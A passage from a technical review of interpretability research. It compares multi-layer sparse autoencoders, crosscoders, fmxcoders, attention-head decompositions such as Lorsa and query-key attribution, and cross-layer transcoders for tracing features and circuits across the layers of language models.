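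For a single token, however, latents were often active at only one layer, and which layer that was could change from token to token. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated a latent's activity on a token as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. Imagine a latent that is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 5 on the other half. On any one token its variance is 0, but over all tokens together it is 2.25. The real latents were close to this pattern:

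- Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for one latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together. A typical latent was thus active over a wide range of layers.
- On a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the latent's own total.

Lawson and colleagues name representation drift, the gradual change in the vectors from layer to layer, as a significant obstacle. If a feature's direction changes, a latent with a fixed direction will stop detecting it. To test this, they first applied a learned linear map to each layer's vectors to bring them closer to their form at the last layer. Latents then stayed active over slightly more layers on a given token, but the overall pattern was the same. The TopK design may also contribute, because with only 32 latents active on each vector, a latent could drop out when others grew stronger, even if its direction was still present.

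The dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as single-layer SAEs did, leaving 8–11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models. So an SAE can describe every layer of a model fairly accurately and still fail to track a feature from one layer to the next.

### A circuit with duplicate latents

Duplicates become a practical problem when researchers try to draw a circuit. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the same task and model that Marks and colleagues had used for sparse feature circuits. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention layer and MLP. They took pairs of sentences whose subjects differed only in number, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and gave a latent in one sentence the value it had in the other. They recorded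 how much this changed each later latent, and how it changed the model's preference between the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs.

In the resulting circuit, latents in the first MLP mark a plural noun, attention heads carry that information to the last token, and latents in the later layers promote plural verbs. Setting a plural-noun latent to its value for a singular noun moved a plural-verb latent in the last layer, on average, 75% of the way to its own value for the singular. Nearly all the important noun latents marked plurals, so the singular seems to be the model's default. The same was true of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

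The circuit also contained latents that behaved almost identically. Two latents in the first MLP both marked plural nouns and had nearly the same effects on everything after them. Two latents in the last attention layer both promoted plural verbs and were always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs had split what should have been single latents, and they write that this greatly complicated their diagrams. They drew latents that shared more than 60% of their connections as one box, but the circuit for their longest sentences was still too complex to draw.

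A different kind of duplication occurred between layers. The verb latents in the last two layers used directions that the model's output matrix converts into verb predictions. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that these latents should not have been counted as belonging to just one of the two layers.

Sharing one dictionary among layers could merge a latent that appears at two of them, but it would not necessarily merge two near-identical latents within one dictionary, because that problem is more likely to depend on the dictionary's width. Some similar latents should also stay separate. In the SAE on the model's token embeddings, for example, one plural latent favoured words for people, another favoured words for objects, and a third favoured words related to art and religion. To decide whether a near-identical pair is one feature, a researcher would have to check whether the two directions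 have different effects through the model's later weights. Solinsky and Pakhomov say that no one has yet devised a procedure for this.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary whose latents read from and write to several layers at once. For activations $a^\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, Lindsey and colleagues define it as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,a^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^\ell_{\text{dec}},$$

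and train it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell - \hat{a}^\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert_2,$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. A latent has a single activity for each token, but it has its own encoder and decoder directions at every layer. It can therefore follow a feature whose direction changes, as long as the feature is active on the same tokens.

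In the example with two MLPs, a crosscoder latent can read 0.5 from A and 0.5 from B. The total of 1.0 exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the latent is active and writes 0.5 back to each site, which lets one latent represent the whole feature. Its penalty is $\lambda \times 1.0 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = \lambda$, the same as for two separate SAE latents with an activity of 0.5 each. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form of the penalty partly to compare the losses of crosscoders and SAEs. If they had combined the two decoder lengths as $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$, the penalty would have favoured latents that span layers.

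However, the crosscoder would learn the same latent if B were amplifying A's output. It joins the two halves into one latent but doesn't show how the model produced them.

Lawson and colleagues had started with a design of this kind and dropped it. A latent with one activity for all layers cannot show which layer a feature appears at on a given token. They also doubted that one set of latents should describe a token at every layer, because attention can greatly change the information at a token's position between early and late layers.

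### Fewer latents, but more computation

Crosscoders are attractive mainly because they could simplify circuits. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third feature, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs would need a latent for each of the two original features at five layers and a latent for the new feature at three, which makes 13. Most of the arrows between these latents would only show a feature causing itself at the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with an arrow from each of the original features to the new one.

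Lindsey and colleagues then compared a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which means the layers shared a lot of structure that it could merge. But training a crosscoder takes as much computation as training a full set of SAEs that are each as wide as the crosscoder, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

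The crosscoder also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model at a given accuracy. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, since a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts once in the crosscoder and up to 18 times in the SAEs. The shorter description is still useful, but the persistence of features across layers could be enough to produce it.

Lindsey and colleagues judged where each latent mattered by its decoder norm at each layer, which is the length of its decoder vector there. For most latents, the norm peaked at one layer and fell off on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many latents had a substantial norm at most or all layers. The team also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, which would take less compute to train. Performance improved steadily as the window grew, and no width stood out as the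 best compromise between performance and compute.

The directions also changed from layer to layer, often substantially even where the norm stayed high, though they were much more stable than expected by chance. A feature that simply remained in the residual stream would keep its direction, so the model must be altering many of these features along the way.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups, which wrote mainly to the stream, mainly to the output, or to both. Latents that wrote to both often had quite different directions at the two sites. MLPs therefore appear to pass on many features without changing what they represent, but write them along new directions. This would also explain why the fixed-direction latents of Lawson and colleagues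 failed to track features.

### What gradual formation can show

If several layers jointly produced a feature, its decoder norm in the residual stream would rise over those layers. In the example with two MLPs, the stream contains 0.5 of the feature after A and 1.0 after B. But the same two values would appear if A alone produced the feature and B amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and write that interpreting gradual formation with confidence would take more research, ideally an analysis of the circuit.

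The crosscoder in the 18-layer experiment is also limited as an account of mechanism. Its latents read from all the layers, so a latent's activity can depend on something that happened after the step it is supposed to explain. To avoid this, Lindsey and colleagues also trained a version in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Cross-layer transcoders do the same but predict MLP outputs. This version of the crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as the full one. It lets a researcher trace an effect at layer 10 to a latent at layer 1 without going through every layer in between. The team warns that such a shortcut probably differs from the causal steps in the model, and describes all of these results as preliminary.

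Some reviews have been less cautious. Barez and colleagues write in 2026 that crosscoders reveal which features persist unchanged and which ones later layers modify. That is true only if a latent that appears to span many layers really depends on them.

### How many layers does a latent depend on?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, then calculated two scores for each latent.

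The first score, norm coherence, uses the decoder norms $N_{i,\ell}$:

$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell N_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell N_{i,\ell}}.$$

It equals 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight. For the second score, functional coherence, Demou and colleagues set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and measured how much the latent's activity $z_i$ changed. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

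$$c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{i,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i,\ell}}, \qquad S_{i,\ell} = \text{average of } \left| \frac{z_i(\text{all layers}) - z_i(\text{without layer } \ell)}{z_i(\text{all layers})} \right|.$$

Norm coherence and functional coherence both run from 1 to 8. A latent that reads from one layer but writes equally to all eight has a norm coherence of 8 and a functional coherence of 1.

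The crosscoder latents were close to that case. On Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. Decoder norms therefore made the latents seem to depend on far more layers than they did.

Demou and colleagues blame two aspects of the standard design. A crosscoder has a separate weight matrix for each layer, and nothing connects a latent's direction at one layer with its direction at another. The loss also doesn't penalize a latent for taking all its information from a single layer.

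Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both. It builds the weights of all layers from a limited set of shared patterns. In the simpler of its two versions, the encoder weight that connects dimension $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ is

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}.$$

Each pattern $r$ consists of a direction (the column $W_{\cdot r}$) and a profile over layers (the column $V_{\cdot r}$), and $U_{ir}$ sets how much latent $i$ uses it. Changing a pattern during training therefore affects many latents and layers together. The main experiments used a more flexible version of this idea, with about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

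The other change is random layer masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on each token, but the fmxcoder still has to rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer missing. A latent that reads from several layers can still work when one of them is missing, unlike a latent that reads only from the missing layer.

### The gains and where they come from

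Demou and colleagues tested how well single latents could identify categories such as a text's language, its news topic or a person's profession. For each category, they picked the latent that separated it best and calculated that latent's F1 score, which is high only if the latent finds most of the right examples and few wrong ones. The table shows the average scores over six tasks, in percent.

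| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did worse than the SAEs on three of the four models and reconstructed the activations less accurately on all four. This does not contradict the results of Lindsey and colleagues, who compared dictionaries with the same total number of latents. Here the crosscoder used an average of 64 active latents per token to reconstruct eight layers, while an SAE with the same settings reconstructed only one layer.

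The fmxcoder's squared error was roughly 25–50% lower than the crosscoder's. On Gemma 2 2B, it was still higher than the SAEs' error, at about 2.0 compared with 1.6. Each result comes from a single training run.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the shared weights. Without masking, the fmxcoder already had its lowest error and highest F1 scores, but its functional coherence was about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled the coherence but lowered the F1 scores by 5 to 9 points. Masking alone did not raise the coherence, so the increase required both changes.

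Demou and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the latents into those that responded to a shared meaning and those that responded to surface patterns such as digits or punctuation. The standard crosscoders had 128 to 405 latents that responded to meaning, and the masked fmxcoders had 1,195 to 3,319. The comparison left out the unmasked fmxcoder, so it does not show how much of the increase came from masking.

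Their examples suggest a link between how widely a latent is spread over layers and whether it represents meaning. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and one for verbs of advocacy had 7.1, while a digit detector had 1.0. But these examples are the extremes of the range. The unmasked fmxcoder was better at identifying topics and professions, which also involve meaning, even though its latents depended on only about two layers on average.

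### Finding spread or imposing it

Whether low functional coherence is a fault depends on how the model produced the feature. Suppose an early layer writes a feature that persists through all eight layers the crosscoder covers. One latent could detect it at a single layer and write it to all eight, which would give a functional coherence of 1. Another could average the readings from all eight layers, which would give 8. Both latents would describe the feature accurately. Lindsey and colleagues required the first arrangement in a version of their crosscoder where latents read from a single layer, and found that version promising for circuit analysis.

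High coherence doesn't show joint production either. The test removes a layer from the crosscoder's input but doesn't change the language model. In the example with two MLPs, removing either input lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the latent stops activating. It would score the maximum of 2 under both amplification and joint production. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to remove A's output inside the model and see whether B still writes its half.

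The number of layers that a latent depends on is largely a result of how the researcher trains the dictionary, so it cannot by itself be a measurement of the model. On Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 without masking to about 4 when each layer had a 10% chance of being masked. When Demou and colleagues instead cut the number of parameters to as little as an eighth, without masking, functional coherence stayed between 1.5 and 2.1.

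Still, training can only make a latent read information that is present. As the masking rate rose to 10%, the squared error grew by only about 5%, so several layers must contain much of the same information. That redundancy was already in the model, but masking made the latents rely on it. But the residual stream would be redundant even if information simply persisted from one layer to the next. F1 also fell by up to 14 points at the highest masking rate, which suggests that masking discourages useful latents that belong to one layer.

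MLP outputs would provide a better test than the residual stream, because a feature that one MLP writes and no other layer changes appears in only that MLP's output. Demou and colleagues have not yet tried their method on MLP outputs. Even there, a latent that spans two layers could reflect a later layer amplifying a feature from an earlier one, so the test would still require intervening on the model or using a toy model with known mechanisms. Some such toy models already exist. Shi and colleagues describe a method of decomposing a network's weights that recovered known mechanisms spanning several layers.

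## What does a one-layer dictionary miss about attention heads?

Attention heads combine information from many tokens, so a computation can be spread across positions in the text as well as across heads and layers. An SAE on the output of an attention layer shows what information reached a token, but not why the heads took it from one earlier token rather than another.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

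A head has two jobs, with separate weights for each. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the current token and $x_j$ the stream at a token it can draw on. Leaving out layer normalisation again, the head computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. The query-key (QK) weights give every pair of tokens a score, and the softmax function in the middle turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The output-value (OV) weights determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

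Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The OV part is simple, with some heads copying "Sally" from its first mention to the end of the text. The QK part determines which word those heads attend to. They attend to "Sally" because heads in an earlier layer have already copied information from the first "Aunt" onto it, and the later heads give high scores to names of aunts and uncles.

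An SAE on the later layer's attention output might have a latent for "Sally" and reconstruct the output perfectly. But the head adds up what it copies before the SAE receives the result, so the latent would look the same if the name had come from a different token. The SAE also can't access the earlier heads, which wrote to another token at another layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained such SAEs and concluded that they don't help explain how attention patterns form. In a multiple-choice question, for example, all the interesting logic is in which answer the model attends to.

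### Heads with several jobs

Attention-output SAEs are more useful for sorting out what each head writes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for every layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one long vector, so each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ has 12 slices, one for each head. The relative length of a slice estimates how much of latent $i$ comes from head $k$:

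$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}.$$

For each of the 144 heads, researchers inspected the ten latents with the largest shares. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related, so those heads may each do only one task. They therefore estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

Kissane and colleagues checked one case without using the SAE. Its latents had suggested that head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10) both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and completes the base64 strings of letters and digits at the end of some URLs. They built a set of test texts for each task and ablated each head of layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss in both sets. This is good evidence that head 10.2 does both tasks, but it doesn't test the 90% estimate for the other heads.

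*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text, suggests that counting dissimilar latents can overstate the number of jobs a head does. One early head clearly had three jobs. It linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks. Another head was harder to classify. It helped to answer multiple-choice questions, label sentiment and continue dialogues, with different latents active in each case, but each time it copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The features marking this content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together.

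Luger and colleagues tentatively conclude that this second head has one general function, though a researcher who saw only its ten top latents might well have thought it had several.

An attention head that does several jobs doesn't necessarily share any of them with other heads. It writes in many dimensions, so it can put unrelated results in different directions, which later layers can read separately. A neuron with several meanings needs other neurons to help distinguish them, because it writes along only one direction.

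### One function divided among heads

In attention superposition, several heads share one function, and each head may also take part in others. This makes single heads misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose tokens S and D both carry a feature, the text's start token doesn't, and the model needs to copy the feature only from S. Head A copies the feature unchanged, and head B copies it with its sign reversed.

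| Source token | Feature | A's attention | B's attention | A writes | B writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together the heads copy the feature only from S, but A attends equally to S and D, and B doesn't attend to S at all. An SAE on the layer's output would correctly show the feature at a strength of 0.5, but neither head's attention pattern would explain why the feature is copied only from S.

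Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer model with multi-token transcoders, dictionaries in which each latent moves between tokens along its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. In the example, A's pattern minus B's gives weights of 0.5 on S, 0 on D and −0.5 on the start token, which is enough to isolate S. When they restricted each latent to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same accuracy, and the latents linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, a combination of heads would also fit better if several heads each performed the whole task in slightly different ways.

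The team also found signs that attention features span layers. One SAE on the values from the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs at the same overall error. But heads compute their values from the residual stream, so features that persisted there from layer 4 to layer 10 could explain the reduction, as with crosscoders.

As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some functions are in attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They wanted to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

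### Backup heads

Redundancy creates a different problem, because it can make an important head look unimportant. A well-known test for GPT-2 small uses sentences that mention two people, such as "John and Mary", and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced the main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others carry this information to the last token, where heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit also has backup heads, which contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, and then copy the name in their place.

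Suppose the name movers normally add 3 units to the model's preference for "Mary", and the backups add 2 units only when the name movers are ablated. Ablating the name movers then lowers the preference by 1 unit instead of 3, and ablating the backups alone changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make the general point that a head's measured importance depends on which other heads are present.

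Compensation also appeared in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. To stop Haiku from copying the name, Kamath and colleagues had to change the QK inputs of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. Heads in later layers had apparently been compensating for the ones that stopped attending. An SAE trained on one attention layer can't show this, because the compensation may happen in a later layer and only after an intervention.

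SAEs clarified an earlier part of the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues knew that the heads passed on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal encoded. Kissane and colleagues found three latents in layer 5 that suggested it records whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with those from altered sentences. Changing the names and adding filler text preserved 93% of the effect on the model's preference, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

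Some heads that look redundant behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both continue repeated sequences, but 5.1 mostly requires at least two matching tokens before the one it copies. When researchers left only one matching token, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build attention routing into the dictionary. Their low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) is the attention counterpart of a transcoder. It learns to predict an attention layer's output from its input. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active on each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces the 32 heads per layer with about 32,000, of which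 128 are active.

A Lorsa head reads one direction from the source tokens and writes one direction at the current token. Its activity is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the amount it reads from token $j$. The terms of the sum therefore show which tokens made the head active.

Several Lorsa heads can divide up a task. In Llama, for example, three heads carry the first number in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

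Lorsa heads and SAE latents from Pythia-160M were also compared on how well a language model could explain them. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, and the other 15 showed no clear difference. Lorsa also recovered known types of head, such as those that continue repeated sequences.

He et al. traced the Lorsa heads back to Pythia's original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. Their main text gives a lower figure for Lorsa heads spread over several originals, about 25%. Both figures may partly reflect Lorsa's sparsity, which favours one small head over two that do the same thing.

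Lorsa learns its own routing rules, so like a transcoder, it can give the right output by the wrong method. In the example with heads A and B, one Lorsa head could attend half to S and half to the start token. This would reproduce the output exactly but hide the cancellation at D. Lorsa also fit better with routing it had learned than with the model's own. It left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it learned its QK weights from a random start, compared with 12.4% when they were fixed to those of the original heads.

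The rules are also still complicated. Groups of Lorsa heads share QK weights, 64 to a group in Pythia, and performance fell sharply when these weights had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Luger and colleagues add that limiting each head to a single output direction splits a general job, such as copying any repeated word, into many narrow ones. Lorsa covers only one layer at a time, and early attempts by He and colleagues to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers failed.

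Researchers can at least include such heads in a larger graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders in attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Explaining a score by pairs of latents

Another approach keeps the model's own heads and explains their scores. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and wrote the stream at each token as a sum of latents. Since a score is linear in both streams, it splits into one term for each pair of latents:

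$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,b} z_a(i)\,z_b(j)\,\big(d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $z_a(i)$ is the activity of latent $a$ at the current token, $z_b(j)$ is the activity of latent $b$ at the source token, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are their decoder directions. As with transcoders, the activities depend on the text but the factor in brackets doesn't. Attribution graphs built from transcoders alone leave this step out, because they treat attention patterns as fixed.

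The method explains some decisions that a list of latents would not explain. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, much of the information used to answer comes from similar latents on "banana", but different heads carry it. One set of heads has high scores when the colour fits the object, and another set does when it doesn't fit. When the team weakened a "yellow" latent and strengthened a "red" one in the query input of these heads only, the first set attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

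A token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. A score of 2 gives a token 88% of the attention if its only competitor scores 0, but 12% if the competitor scores 4. The researchers can inspect every token's score, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. SAE errors also hide some sources of information. In a question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to a "correct answer" latent at 1945. The researchers could not fully explain how the model computed that latent, because error nodes obscured the information from other tokens.

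Explaining one attention score also doesn't show how the head behaves on other texts. The pairs of latents suggested that the head linking the two tokens of a year does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Other researchers look for the relevant directions inside a head's QK weights. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the attention scores of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B among small interpretable subspaces.

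### Reading a latent's role from the weights

The factor in brackets can also be calculated for a whole dictionary without any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated it for residual-stream SAEs and the heads of the next layer. They treated each latent as the query, with every latent in the dictionary as a possible key, and applied the softmax. A latent is a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, ten keys together receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a *key hub* if the ten queries that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

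| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These roles may not match the text on which a latent is active. Liu and Deng also found that about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models promote a coherent group of output words. In most Gemma layers, the other latents had stronger attention scores, so descriptions based on words may miss much of what an SAE's latents do.

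Ablation supported the predictions. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the chosen head's attention more than removing a comparable latent active on the same token. The same was true of key hubs in 88–98% of pairs, though removing one typically changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.001. These tests measured only attention, so they don't show how much the changes affected the model's answers.

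The scores also depend on the dictionary's width. Liu and Deng show how feature splitting could dilute them. Suppose a latent with direction $x$ has a score of $s$ with some key, and a wider dictionary replaces it with two latents, $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$. Their scores are $\alpha s$ and $(1-\alpha)s$. When both are active, their scores add up to $s$ in the model, but the method evaluates each latent separately. With $s = 13$ for one key and 0 for 16,383 others, the original latent gives that key 96% of its attention. If the latent is split equally, each half has a score of 6.5 and gives that key only 4%.

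However, this derivation leaves out layer normalisation. The method normalises each latent's direction separately, which would restore $\alpha x$ to its full length and cancel the dilution. Splitting would still dilute the score if the new latents had different directions. If each lay at 45° to $x$ and the head responded only to the component along $x$, each would have a score of 9.2 and give the key 37% of its attention.

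Liu and Deng suggest splitting as one reason for Llama's low figures, since its dictionary had 32,768 latents and Gemma 2 9B's had 16,384. But the models also differ, and a wider dictionary adds competitors even if no latents split. Doubling the number of other keys in the example lowers 96% to 93%, which is below the threshold. In a real text, only a small part of the dictionary is active, so each latent has far fewer competitors. Isolating the effect of splitting would require comparing dictionaries of different widths on one model and limiting the competition to latents that occur together.

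### What remains unexplained about routing

Even an exact account of one head's scores may depend on what earlier heads wrote. Luger's team found a head in Haiku that attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the seemingly irrelevant word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head often links a place to something that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They had to trace the information through two layers by hand to find this.

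Automating such searches is difficult because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. Kamath's team avoids this by placing an SAE at every layer, so each step passes through the heads of only one layer. But the effects of latents through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

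The basic units of attention are also unclear. An MLP latent has one direction that detects it and one that it writes, so a short description can often cover it, but a head's QK weights compare two tokens along many directions at once. Luger and colleagues think some attention functions may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. If so, splitting those functions into simpler parts would not accurately describe how the head routes information.

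## Do cross-layer transcoders recover the model's real steps?

Per-layer transcoders tend to use several similar latents for a feature that spans several layers, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses CLTs to trace how Anthropic's models get from a prompt to the next token. Merging repeated steps makes the resulting graphs shorter and easier to read, but a CLT can also merge steps that are really different.

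### One encoder and many decoders

Each latent in a CLT belongs to a layer. It reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP and helps to predict the output of that MLP and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's latents are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell),$$

and the prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all the latents so far:

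$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

In a 12-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder latent at layer 5 has eight decoder directions, one for each MLP from layer 5 to layer 12. A latent in a per-layer transcoder has one. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, so an early latent can lower the loss by reducing the error at a late layer.

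In the earlier example, MLPs A and B each write half of a feature. A CLT latent at A's layer can predict both halves, so no latent is needed at B's layer. This is true whether B computes its half independently or amplifies A's.

### From dictionary to graph

The simplest way to use a CLT is to replace the outputs of all the MLPs with its predictions and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, so they can grow through the layers.

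To explain a particular prompt, the team builds a local replacement model, which takes three things from the original model's run on that prompt:

- the attention patterns;
- the scaling factors of layer normalisation;
- the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction, which becomes an error node.

The local model reproduces the original model's activations exactly because its error nodes add back whatever the CLT got wrong. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the CLT is accurate.

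With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to a latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, as it was for per-layer transcoders. Along the direct route through the residual stream, latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot e_t$$

to latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder direction of $s$ for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. Suppose $s$ is at layer 1 with an activity of 2, and its decoders for layers 1, 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 with the encoder of a latent at layer 4. The contribution is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. Routes through attention heads add similar terms, but the frozen patterns leave out why the heads attend where they do, which is what query-key attribution tries to explain.

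An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The arrow in the example would show only the total of 1.2, not the three layers that contribute to it. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

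### What the graph scores reward

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders using three scores. All three use the absolute values of the arrows' weights, rescaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from the node to the output.

- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.
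- The *completeness score* is the share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens and latents rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.
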